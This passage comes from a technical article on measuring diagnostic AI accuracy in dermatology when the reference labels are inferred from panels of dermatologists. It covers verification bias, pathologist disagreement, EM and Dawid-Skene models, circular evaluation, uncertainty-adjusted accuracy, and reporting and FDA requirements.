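The number of verified cancers probably matters more than the percentage of patients verified. Verifying 20% of 250 patients means verifying 50, and at 8% prevalence only about four of those are infected. Even the 20 melanomas among 200 random biopsies would leave the estimate of one dermatologist's sensitivity uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

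### Biopsying only the suspicious lesions

If surgeons biopsy only the lesions that at least two of the four dermatologists flagged, the results can seem to confirm the model's 8% prevalence while missing the 20 hidden melanomas. They would biopsy about 93 of the 1,000 lesions and find about 80 melanomas, the same number the model implies. Each hidden melanoma has only a 1.4% chance of being flagged by at least two dermatologists, so the biopsies will usually include none of them.

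To correct this, the surgeons can also biopsy a random tenth of the other 907 lesions. Those 91 biopsies find two melanomas on average. Each of the two counts as ten, so the weighted total is 80 + 2 × 10, or 100, which is the true number of melanomas. Counting all the biopsies equally would give 82 melanomas among 184 lesions, a prevalence of 45%.

The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise. If exactly two of the 91 biopsies show melanoma, the 95% confidence interval for the number of melanomas among the 907 lesions runs from about 2 to 70. A larger random sample would narrow the interval, but it would mean cutting out more lesions that nobody suspects.

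When nobody planned the sampling, the evaluator has to work out the weights afterwards. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a correction by Begg and Greenes. It calculates the proportion of verified patients with a given test result who have the disease, then applies that proportion to unverified patients with the same result. This works if the decision to verify depended only on the test result. Multiple imputation can also use information such as age or symptoms to fill in several plausible diagnoses for each unverified patient.

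Both methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced the decision, and the data can't confirm this. A surgeon may have removed an innocent-looking mole because the patient said it had started to bleed. If nobody recorded the bleeding, the biopsied moles will make the other innocent-looking moles seem more dangerous than they are. Neither method can make up for a group with no biopsies. In Seville, all 91 biopsies were of lesions that the whole panel had called cancer, so they could not reveal missed cancers.

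Follow-up avoids unnecessary surgery, but it may define the disease differently. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed it had an X-ray, while most of those who passed had a telephone call 7 to 10 days later. However, 181 of those who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

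A slow-growing melanoma could likewise be mistaken for a mole at a six-month follow-up. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test, so an evaluator could give one result for biopsied lesions and another for lesions that doctors only monitored.

### Pathologists disagree too

A biopsy supplies independent evidence, but a pathologist still has to interpret it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%.

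| Final diagnosis | Lesions | All eight agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 49% | 0.73 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 14% | 0.43 |
| Mole | 373 | 64% | 0.74 |
| Other | 147 | 54% | 0.81 |

The panel had no majority for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas that were at most 1 mm thick, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones. The most experienced pathologist decided the cases without a majority. This pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and non-invasive melanoma less often, so the final labels partly reflect one person's threshold for calling a melanoma invasive.

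The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital pathologist's for 118 lesions, or 14.9%. The panel changed 15 diagnoses from mole to melanoma and 23 from melanoma to mole. The hospital that disagreed least with the panel (5.7%) required a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma. That may have reduced disagreement, but its doctors also often examined ambiguous lesions with a laser microscope before surgery.

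Agreement varies with the choice of cases. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports a kappa of only 0.48 between the original diagnosis and an expert review of 121 pigment-cell tumours. The review radically changed the diagnosis in 25% of them, though these were cases that a specialist melanoma unit had re-examined. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* reports a weighted kappa of about 0.7 among 16 experts who diagnosed 48 lesions, after researchers grouped their diagnoses into broader classes. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

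Some of the disagreement may come from the disease itself. According to *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, pigment-cell growths mostly lie on a spectrum from benign to malignant, and pathologists agree most about those at the two ends. Whether a lesion in the middle is called melanoma may depend on where the pathologist sets the cutoff, and a two-class model then simplifies the true state as well as the labels.

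Small errors in pathology matter most when surgeons biopsy lesions that look harmless. Suppose the pathologist wrongly calls 1% of benign lesions melanomas. The random sample of 91 contains about 89 benign lesions, so it would produce almost one false melanoma on average, besides the two real ones. After weighting, the estimate of melanomas among the unsuspicious lesions would rise from 20 to about 29.

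At least two pathologists should therefore read these biopsies without seeing the dermatologists' labels. Haggenmüller and colleagues favour using two pathologists or a virtual panel. If the pathologists still disagree, the evaluator can treat pathology as a very accurate but fallible rater in the model. Its errors should depend less on the photographs than another dermatologist's would.

### Signs that only experts can judge

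For dermoscopic patterns such as maple-leaf areas, which no biopsy can confirm, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as the true class. Spencer describes a similar problem in court. If a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is too weak, "guilty" is factually correct and "not guilty" is legally correct. Similarly, vessels too faint to see in a photograph are present in the skin but absent from the image. The instructions to the panel should state whether it is judging the skin or the image.

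Once the definition is clear, an evaluator can test whether the inferred labels are repeatable. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists read the same set of 48 slides twice, at least eight months apart, so they were unlikely to remember their first answers. A dermatology panel could relabel its images after a similar gap, and the evaluator could run EM separately on each round. If many inferred labels change, an AI system can't be expected to match them closely. Even if few change, the panel may be making the same mistake both times.

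A new panel is a harder test, especially if its members trained elsewhere, and agreement within one panel can't replace it. In *Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer*, observers agreed on 95.2% of judgements about patterns and 91.75% of those about colours, but these percentages aren't corrected for chance, and all 715 images came from 33 patients. The evaluator should run EM on the new panel's labels alone, then compare the inferred labels with those from the first panel, sign by sign. Fitting one model to both panels would hide differences in how they define a sign.

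An inferred sign can also help predict something that a laboratory can verify. The evaluator could compare the share of confirmed cancers among lesions with and without maple-leaf areas, using randomly chosen or properly weighted biopsies. Such predictions can be only modestly accurate. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from images whether 184 melanomas were invasive. Each agreed with the pathology report on 67% to 76% of them, compared with the 60% they would have got right by calling every melanoma invasive.

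The people who label the sign should not also make the diagnosis, because someone who has already recognised a cancer may tick the signs that usually go with it. Even a strong prediction wouldn't prove that the sign has the right name. If a whole panel labels globules as ovoid nests, that label may still predict basal cell carcinoma very well, and the error may go unnoticed until dermatologists from another clinic label the same images.

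## Scoring an AI system against inferred labels

When evaluators score an AI system against labels inferred from a panel, they measure how often it agrees with those labels. This agreement equals its accuracy only if the labels are right. The earlier example had 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas. If the inferred labels mark 80 melanomas and miss the 20 that look benign to every dermatologist, a perfect AI system that flags all 100 gets 20 false positives. Its measured specificity is 900/920, or 97.8%, and its measured positive predictive value is 80%. A system that reproduces the inferred labels scores 100% on every measure, even though it misses 20 melanomas.

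Real systems fall in between. Systems X and Y below each wrongly flag 18 of the 900 benign lesions. X flags 76 of the obvious melanomas and 15 of the hidden ones, while Y flags 78 of the obvious melanomas and one of the hidden ones.

| System | Melanomas missed | Sensitivity against the labels | Specificity against the labels | Positive predictive value against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 97.8% | 80% |
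| Copy of the panel | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X | 9 | 95% | 96.4% | 70% |
| Y | 21 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 80% |

Y beats X on all three measures, although it misses more than twice as many melanomas. For a yes-or-no label, the system's true error rate is

disagreement with the labels − label error rate + 2 × share of cases where system and label are both wrong

X disagrees with 37 labels and shares 5 of the panel's 20 errors, so it makes 37 − 20 + (2 × 5) = 27 real mistakes. Y disagrees with 21 labels but shares 19 of the errors, so it makes 39. An evaluator can't observe the number of shared errors, which can be no larger than the number of label errors. The system that agrees more with the labels is therefore certain to be more accurate only if its lead in agreement exceeds twice the label error rate. Here that would take a lead of more than four percentage points, and Y leads by 1.6.

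To rank X and Y, an evaluator needs better evidence only for the lesions on which their answers differ, at most 58 of the 1,000. On the rest, both systems are right or both are wrong.

### What it means to beat a dermatologist

No AI system or dermatologist can match a panel's labels better than the panel itself. When researchers report that an AI system outperformed dermatologists on these labels, they mean that it agreed with the panel more often than the dermatologists did.

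*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) used three dermatologists per case to set the reference diagnosis. On 963 cases, the system's first diagnosis matched the reference 67% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists, 45% for primary care doctors and 41% for nurse practitioners. The formal claim was only that the system was no more than five percentage points worse than the dermatologists. When three diagnoses were allowed, the system scored 90% and the dermatologists 75%, but a doctor who writes down one diagnosis has fewer chances to match the reference than a system that always offers three.

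Some of the clinicians' errors were about wording. Several wrote "contact dermatitis" where the reference was "allergic contact dermatitis", which counted as wrong. Others named the disease that had caused a dark patch when the reference named the patch itself. The system had trained on thousands of cases labelled in the same format, so it may have learned conventions that the clinicians had to guess. Leaving out these two conditions raised everyone's scores by 2–4% and did not change the conclusions.

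The mix of conditions can matter more. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a newer system on photographs from Californian clinics. The panel's top diagnosis was among the system's first three for 74% of the cases clinicians photographed, and among the dermatologists' first three for 79%. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix in the system's training data, without changing the system or the reference labels, the system scored 84% and the dermatologists 77%.

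*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more basic objection that an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answer is very uncertain. If a fresh panel would call a lesion melanoma half the time, even the best dermatologist can expect to match its label only half the time, the same as a coin flip. A tie between an AI system and a dermatologist on such cases is therefore no evidence that either is skilled. This may partly explain why the best AI model and the held-out dermatologist in Dolphin and Knowles' comparison scored within a point of each other, both below 30%.

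Evaluators can at least report separate scores for cases where the panel agreed and cases where it disagreed. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases where at least two of the three dermatologists gave the same first diagnosis, and reached the same conclusions.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if the AI system helped produce the labels it is scored against. Suppose two dermatologists and an AI system answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority answer becomes the label. The system disagrees with the label only when both dermatologists outvote it, so it scores 84%. Against the majority of three such dermatologists, the same system would score 74%. A system that guesses at random would score 66% on the first test and 50% on the second.

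The same arithmetic inflates the score of a dermatologist who belongs to the panel. That dermatologist would score 84%, while an equally accurate AI system outside the panel would score 74%. Dolphin and Knowles avoided this by leaving the dermatologist being compared out of the reference. With EM labels, the evaluator also has to refit the model after removing someone, because that person's votes affected the estimated error rates of the others. Removing one dermatologist from a panel of four leaves three, which is too few to test the fit, so a panel of five would be safer.

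Training can make an evaluation circular too. If the same dermatologists label the training and test images, as they largely did for Matas and colleagues' basal cell carcinoma system, a system can score well by learning their habits. For example, if the panel regularly mistakes globules for ovoid nests, a system that learns the same mistake will get credit for repeating it on the test images.

Splitting the images by patient or date doesn't prevent this. Liu and colleagues trained on cases from 2010 to 2017, tested on cases from 2017 and 2018, and had no patient in both sets. That stops a system from recognising a lesion from training, but labellers' habits can carry over from one year to the next.

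Even when images are split by patient, duplicates can put the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Cino and colleagues found the same lesion under several identification numbers in a public collection. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, removed near duplicates and irrelevant images from six dermatology test sets, and also found wrong labels. If a mislabelled lesion is in both the training and test sets, a system that memorises the wrong label is scored as correct on the test image.

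The best safeguard is a separate test panel, preferably from clinics that did not supply the training labels. Its members should finish labelling before they see the system's output, and the evaluator should finalise the inferred labels before calculating any scores. If a system scores much worse against the new panel's labels than against the old panel's, it may have been imitating the old panel, or the new panel may define the signs differently. A new panel won't help with the 20 hidden melanomas, because they look benign to its members too.

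### The AI system as one more rater

An evaluator can also add the AI system to the Dawid-Skene model as another rater. EM then estimates the system's sensitivity and specificity together with the dermatologists', allowing for mistakes in the panel's labels. The model's assumptions also apply to the system, most importantly that its errors are independent of the dermatologists' errors among cases with the same true class.

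In a hypothetical panel, three dermatologists are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, and half the lesions are positive. Two AI systems are each right about 90% of the time. One makes errors unrelated to the panel's, while the other has learned to reproduce the panel's majority vote, which is right 89.6% of the time. With unlimited images, the systems would get these scores.

| What the evaluator compares the system with | Independent system | Copy of the majority |
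|---|---|---|
| The true classes | 90% | 90% |
| The panel's majority vote | 82% | 100% |
| Labels drawn from the panel's posterior probabilities | 76% | 90% |
| The Dawid-Skene model, with the system as a fourth rater | 90% | 100% |

For the third comparison, the evaluator draws labels at random, so that a lesion with a posterior of 0.8 is labelled positive in 80% of draws, and averages the scores over many draws. This gives the copy its true accuracy but underrates the independent system by 14 points. Entering the systems as raters correctly estimates the independent system's accuracy but not the copy's. EM, started from the majority vote, treats the copy's answers as the truth and raises each dermatologist's estimated accuracy from 80% to 84%.

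An evaluator can use the split votes to detect a system that copies the panel. When these dermatologists split two to one, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so a perfect system would side with the lone dermatologist in 20% of the splits. The independent system would do so in 26%. A system that almost never does so is probably imitating the panel. The evaluator should estimate the 20% from the dermatologists' labels alone, because the labels of a system that copies them would distort the estimate.

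A system trained on biopsy results instead of the panel's labels has less opportunity to copy the dermatologists. But if it uses the same photographs, it and the dermatologists may misclassify the same lesions because their appearance is misleading.

### Images that fool both networks and dermatologists

Cino and colleagues' study is evidence that this happens. They trained five types of neural network on ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin images, and tested each only on images it had not trained on. All five misclassified the same 823 images. The researchers then shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, and in nearly all shuffles the five had at most three errors in common. The networks had learned from the same data, so their shared errors could still have been a peculiarity of the training.

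The six dermatologists' answers make that less likely. Their kappa against the reference labels was 0.61 on the control images, which every network had classified correctly, and 0.08 on the hard images, which every network had misclassified, while their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 29.6%. For melanoma, the panel's majority diagnosis had a sensitivity of 90% on the controls and 53% on the hard images, and a specificity of 88% and 65%. If the networks' and dermatologists' errors had been independent, sensitivity and specificity would have been about the same in both groups. The panel reached a majority diagnosis on 14 of the hard basal cell carcinomas and diagnosed none of them correctly.

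The comparison probably overstates how strong the link is on a typical set of images, because it leaves out all the images that some networks classified correctly and others missed. Missing the same image also doesn't always mean giving the same wrong diagnosis, and an AI system would get undeserved credit only when the wrong diagnoses match. On a yes-or-no question such as "is this a melanoma?", though, two wrong answers always match.

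Poor photographs explain part of the problem. Blur or other quality problems made 18 of the 270 images difficult for the dermatologists to diagnose, and such images were more common in the hard group. An automatic filter with a cut-off that removed 83% of the blurred images also discarded 37% of the good ones.

### Turning ranked lists into one label

Dermatologists often write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible diagnoses in order of plausibility. Liu and colleagues combined these lists with an inverse-rank vote. A dermatologist's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point. Diagnoses tied for a place share its points equally. The evaluator adds up each diagnosis's points across all the dermatologists and divides by the total for all diagnoses. The diagnosis with the largest share becomes the label.

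*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2023), the later version of the paper by Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, prints the six lists for the lesion that might have been a hemangioma or a melanoma. These are the points for those two diagnoses.

| Dermatologist's list | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Pyogenic granuloma, then hemangioma, then melanoma | 1/2 | 1/3 |
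| Angiokeratoma, then atypical mole | 0 | 0 |
| Hemangioma, then a tie between mole, melanoma and bruising | 1 | 1/6 |
| A tie between hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 1 |
| Hemangioma, then melanoma, then mole | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The diagnoses total 8.67 points, so hemangioma gets 33% and melanoma 27%, and the label is hemangioma. If the one dermatologist who couldn't choose had put melanoma first and tied the other two for second place, the label would have been melanoma, by 3.00 points to 2.75.

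The vote also gives more weight to doctors who hedge. A list with three places contributes 1.83 points in total, while a doctor confident enough to write only "melanoma" contributes one. The vote doesn't estimate any doctor's accuracy, so it treats a list the same way regardless of who wrote it.

Rikhye and colleagues still used this vote in 2025, with a list of 419 conditions. All three dermatologists agreed on the diagnosis in 249 of the 539 cases that patients had photographed themselves, and all three disagreed in 145 (27%). The vote gives those 145 cases a label that counts as much in the final score as a unanimous one.

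### Replacing the label with a distribution

The method of combining experts' labels can affect a whole competition. Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker examined this problem in *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, using the Gleason2019 challenge, where AI systems analysed tissue images on which the experts often disagreed. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues observed in *Discrepancy Ratio* that earlier research had focused on noisy labels in training and neglected their effect on evaluation.

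Stutz and colleagues replace the single label for each case with a set of *plausibilities*, which are probabilities for the 419 conditions that add up to 100%. Because six lists can't determine these exactly, a statistical model generates 1,000 sets of plausibilities that are compatible with the lists. If one set spreads its probability over several conditions, the case itself is ambiguous. If the sets differ, more or better opinions might have given a clearer answer.

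One of their two models builds on the inverse-rank vote. It generates sets that vary around the vote's shares by an amount that depends on the *reliability setting*. This setting works like a number of annotators, so a higher value means less variation, and an infinite value reproduces the original vote. For the lesion above, melanoma would overtake hemangioma in about 40% of the sets at a reliability of 10, 22% at 100 and 1% at 1,000.

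The other is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which describes how a doctor might write a ranked list. The doctor picks the first diagnosis with a probability equal to its plausibility, removes it, and picks the next from what remains. If hemangioma has a plausibility of 0.5, melanoma 0.3 and mole 0.2, the probability of the list "hemangioma, melanoma, mole" is

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30

When a list contains ties, the model adds the probabilities of every order the list allows. A doctor who ties hemangioma and melanoma for first place could have written either one first, so the probability is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.51. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all six lists, and the algorithm samples plausibilities that make the lists likely. It counts every list several times to raise the reliability. The two models' settings are not comparable.

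The lists do not determine the right reliability. Stutz and colleagues let the evaluator choose it, using knowledge of the labelling task or rating data, and recommend trying a range of values when the choice is difficult.

The score is then an average over the generated sets. For N cases, M sets per case and a system that names k candidates,

uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = (1/NM) × the sum over all cases i and sets m of hit(i, m)

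where hit(i, m) is 1 if the most plausible condition in set m for case i is among the system's k candidates, and 0 otherwise. With a single fixed label for each case, this reduces to ordinary accuracy.

On the disputed lesion, model A, which left out melanoma, scored 0.70 under the Plackett-Luce model and 0.52 under the one based on the inverse-rank vote. Model B, which included melanoma, scored 1.00 and 0.99. Model A's 0.70 is the share of sets in which one of its candidates ranked first, and it depends on the chosen reliability. It does not mean that this patient had a 70% chance of having a diagnosis on model A's list.

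### Uncertainty across the whole test set

Stutz and colleagues measured how certain each label was by the share of the 1,000 sets in which the same condition came first. At a medium reliability, this share was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases. The abstract describes the uncertainty as significant for "most data points", a stronger claim than this result supports. The same cases were usually uncertain under both models, with a correlation of 0.9.

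Across the whole test set, a system's top-three accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), which uses the same collection, reports 1,949 test cases and a top-three accuracy of 72.6% for one classifier. The usual 95% confidence interval for that accuracy would also be about 4 points wide. This interval accounts only for the number of cases, so it leaves out the variation between sets, which is of similar size.

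When comparing two systems, an evaluator should subtract one score from the other within each set, then look at the spread of the differences. A set that lowers one system's score may also lower the other's, so the difference can be much more certain than either score.

The ranking of the four classifiers that Stutz and colleagues tested also depended on the measure. Scores were much lower and the order of the classifiers changed under a stricter measure, which requires a system's two or three candidates to be exactly the two or three most plausible conditions. A developer who chooses the system with the best ordinary accuracy might therefore get one whose second and third suggestions are poor.

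Merging the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. This undermines a common safety measure, accuracy on high-risk cases, because it isn't clear which cases are high-risk. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases. They attributed the disagreement in a few cases to careless or inexperienced annotators, but in most to inconclusive images or missing information, which more opinions on the same photographs would not fix.

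Stutz and colleagues conclude that evaluation against the voted label typically overestimates performance. That is plausible for their classifiers, because training on inverse-rank shares encourages a classifier to imitate the vote. In the earlier table, averaging over uncertain labels lowered the copy's score from 100% to 90%, its true accuracy. But it also lowered the independent system's score from 82% to 76%, even though that system's true accuracy was 90%. An uncertainty-adjusted score can therefore underestimate a system that uses information the panel doesn't have.

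A system that can name only one diagnosis may be unable to reach 100% on this measure. The highest possible score is the average certainty of the labels, so it would help to report this maximum beside every system's result.

### One true class or many plausible ones

The Dawid-Skene model estimates every rater's error rates from all the cases together, and its posterior probabilities represent uncertainty about which single class is the true one. Stutz and colleagues instead fit each case separately and do not estimate individual error rates. They apply one reliability setting to all dermatologists, so a careless one counts as much as a careful one. Their method needs no record of who labelled what and can handle ranked lists over 419 conditions, which is far too many for full confusion matrices.

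The two approaches also treat a large divided panel differently. Suppose 100 dermatologists, each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, split 60 to 40 on a lesion, and both answers are equally common overall. The Dawid-Skene model puts the odds of the majority answer at about a trillion to one, because it treats the 40 dissenting votes as independent mistakes. In Stutz and colleagues' framework, the plausibilities settle near 60% and 40%, which seems a better description of an ambiguous photograph. But the 60% answer would come first in most of the generated sets, so ordinary uncertainty-adjusted accuracy would treat the other answer as mostly wrong. Only measures that include lower-ranked answers, such as the stricter one above, would reflect the remaining ambiguity.

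The Dawid-Skene assumption seems reasonable for a dermoscopic sign that is either in the image or not. It is also reasonable for a cancer that a biopsy could confirm, since the patient either has it or doesn't, however unclear the photograph. The plausibilities instead suit the question of how strongly the available images support each diagnosis. A system can do well on that question by listing melanoma as a possibility for a lesion that turns out to be harmless.

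Stutz and colleagues' method also assumes that the dermatologists' opinions are independent given the plausibilities, and it can't reveal a melanoma that the whole panel calls a mole. If all six dermatologists write only "mole", mole will rank first in nearly every generated set, so an AI system that correctly names only melanoma will score close to zero on that lesion.

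## Reporting the standard and meeting regulators' requirements

A reader who sees only an AI system's score can't tell whether the reference labels combine four independent opinions or mostly repeat one dermatologist's. *Reporting guidelines*, which list what a paper should disclose, cover some of this information. *STARD 2015*, the general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, explains that disclosure matters because sensitivity and specificity can differ between studies when researchers define the reference standard differently.

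### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated a widely used checklist for studies of AI and medical images. Five of its 44 items concern the reference standard. Authors should describe how they obtained the standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, and explain why they chose it and what errors it may contain. They should state the number of annotators and the annotators' qualifications and instructions. They should also explain how they annotated the test set, measured variation between and within raters, and resolved disagreements.

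Tejani and colleagues want authors to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" or "gold standard", because even a label that everyone treats as true may be uncertain. None of the five items mentions labels calculated by a statistical model. But the first item covers EM labels in practice, because nobody could replicate them without knowing the algorithm and its settings.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) adapts the general STARD guideline to AI. According to *TRIAGE*, which covers the assessment of clinical AI, STARD-AI explicitly requires transparent reporting of the reference standard. Because this requirement is general, it applies to a standard inferred from dermatologists' labels as well as to one based on biopsy.

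STARD-BLCM, first published in a veterinary journal, is the guideline that deals directly with inferred classes. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) summarise its main additions in *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models*. Authors should say what the latent class means biologically, describe the model and its assumptions in detail, and justify any priors. The guideline focuses on Bayesian models, but Kostoulas and colleagues consider it relevant to other estimation methods, which would include EM. They cite a meta-analysis in which 28% of latent class studies reported no evidence of checking the assumptions or the fit.

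STARD-BLCM is for studies that estimate the accuracy of the tests included in a latent class model. An AI evaluation usually also uses the model's classes as labels to score a system outside the model. An evaluator would therefore do best to follow STARD-BLCM for the labels and CLAIM or STARD-AI for the rest of the study.

It is easy to define the latent class wrongly. *All that glitters is not gold* explains, using the example of an intestinal worm, that the combination of tests determines what the class means. If several tests look for eggs in the same faecal sample, the class is closer to "eggs in this sample" than to "infected patient". By the same reasoning, four dermatologists who label one photograph define a class closer to "looks like a basal cell carcinoma in this photograph" than to "has a basal cell carcinoma".

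A completed checklist doesn't show that a study is sound. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, warns on its *STARD-BLCM* page that these guidelines cannot be used to appraise whether a study is well designed. The answers on a checklist may also be inaccurate. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers, of which 12 supplied a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 mentioned following CLAIM but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked individual items, they could confirm 81% of the claims on average.

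### What the FDA asks of an expert panel

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what companies should submit when seeking to market an AI-enabled device. The draft is not in force, and its recommendations are nonbinding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

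FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each case. There should be evidence from current medical and regulatory practice that the standard establishes a patient's true status for the task in question. The definition doesn't require a laboratory test, and FDA lists extra information that a company should provide when the standard comes from clinicians:

- the grading protocol and the data the clinicians received
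- how the company collected their evaluations and settled disagreements
- the number of clinicians, their qualifications and the blinding arrangements
- how much the clinicians varied, and whether that is within commonly accepted limits

The last point could cause problems for dermoscopic patterns. A company would struggle to defend a panel that agreed as little as the one in Seville did on the spoke-wheel pattern, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.26.

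FDA also recommends that annotators work independently, without knowing one another's decisions, a condition that EM also requires. In a diagnostic study, the people who supply the reference result should not know the device's output, and the device's users should not know the reference result.

The draft's passages on reference standards and annotation don't mention labels inferred by a statistical model. The wording seems broad enough to allow such labels, since a weighted vote is one way of settling disagreements. Posterior probabilities could also help the company meet the draft's requests for a description of the standard's uncertainty and a strategy for equivocal cases. But the company would still need evidence that EM labels establish a patient's true status, and a good statistical fit wouldn't provide it.

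The draft cites FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a final guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, as an example of a reference standard. For other devices, companies can ask the relevant review division for feedback before they apply, through FDA's Q-Submission Program. A company that plans to use EM labels should ask before it recruits the panel, because dermatologists who have already discussed the images can no longer label them independently.

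FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A company with images from only one Spanish province would therefore probably need more data, however good its labels were.

Developers of eye-imaging devices have used many kinds of panel. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers Europe, Australia and America, examined 167 datasets used to test the accuracy of such devices. One grader had labelled 29 of them, two graders 43, and three or more graders 41. For the other 54, about a third, the number of graders wasn't specified. Where graders disagreed, some studies used a majority vote or asked a senior clinician to decide, and others had the graders discuss or re-examine the image until they agreed.

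Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where the grader and the AI disagreed. This favours the AI, because errors it shares with the grader are never reviewed and count as correct. Suppose the grader and the AI are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and 50 of those errors are the same. They agree on 900 cases, including the 50 that both got wrong. A perfect adjudicator reviews the other 100 and sides with the AI on 50 of them. The AI then scores 95%, although its true accuracy is 90%. An evaluator who wants to adjudicate should also include a random sample of the cases on which the grader and the AI agreed.

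### The raters and their raw labels

An evaluator should report how many raters there were, where they trained, what instructions they received and exactly what they saw. Shared training makes shared errors more likely, and what the raters saw helps determine what the latent class means. If only some raters knew the patient's history, they were answering a slightly different question from the others.

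The raw labels should be public where privacy allows, with a code for each rater and one row for each label. Other researchers can then refit the model, leave out a rater or combine the labels by a different rule. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five experienced clinicians discussed 110 images until they agreed unanimously on each one. The researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which images the panel initially disagreed on or fit a Dawid-Skene model to its opinions.

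The evaluator should also report which cases were left out of the final test set. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, two radiologists had to agree on a mammogram before it could be included. If that rule removed mammograms on which they couldn't agree, the rest were probably easier to read than those in a typical clinic.

Software that rejects poor images can have the same effect. FDA gives the example of two phone-based devices that detect a skin disease using the same diagnostic model. The one with the stricter image filter may look more accurate only because it discards difficult cases. FDA suggests recalculating the score as if the system had failed on every rejected image. If a filter rejects 100 of 1,000 images and the system is right on 810 of the other 900, its accuracy is 90% on the accepted images but 81% in this worst case. The same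 calculation would work for images that the panel called impossible to grade.

### The model and its estimates

The description of the model should include the software version, starting values, stopping rule, any priors and the cut-off used to turn probabilities into labels. The stopping rule alone can change a rater's estimated sensitivity, as in the X-ray example.

The evaluator should choose these settings before seeing any AI scores. FDA recommends fixing the protocol and the statistical analysis plan in advance because later choices can bias the results. A developer who tries five labelling models and reports the one that gives the best score has effectively fitted the reference standard to the AI system.

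The paper should also report each rater's estimated error rates, with intervals. These rates can reveal a rater who rarely recognises a particular sign, or a solution in which the two classes have swapped labels. The evaluator can get the intervals with a *bootstrap*. This means drawing patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then rerunning EM and rescoring the AI system. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each error rate and for the system's score.

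Drawing patients rather than images matters because two photographs of one patient are not independent evidence. The FDA warns that ignoring such repeated observations can make intervals too narrow. Starting every run from the majority vote should usually keep the class names consistent. The intervals don't account for errors that the raters share.

The paper should include the checks of fit, not just state that the model fitted well. With four raters and a yes-or-no label, a small table can show the observed and predicted counts for all 16 answer patterns. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues note in *Diagnostic accuracy in the presence of an imperfect reference standard* that researchers rarely evaluate their models thoroughly.

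### Overruled majorities and other labelling rules

The number of labels on which the model differs from the majority shows how much difference the model made. Two-two splits should be counted separately because they have no majority. It also helps to report whose answers the changed labels match. If most match one dermatologist's, the inferred standard depends heavily on that person's estimated accuracy. Readers of the Seville study can work this out only indirectly, from published distances, and still can't tell how many of the disputed labels were ties.

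Studies should also report the AI system's score under other reasonable labelling rules, such as a majority vote and a model that allows for shared errors. *TRIAGE* likewise recommends testing results under alternative labelling assumptions. For yes-or-no labels, the system's accuracy under two rules can't differ by more than the share of images they label differently, so if they disagree on 2% of images, accuracy differs by at most two percentage points.

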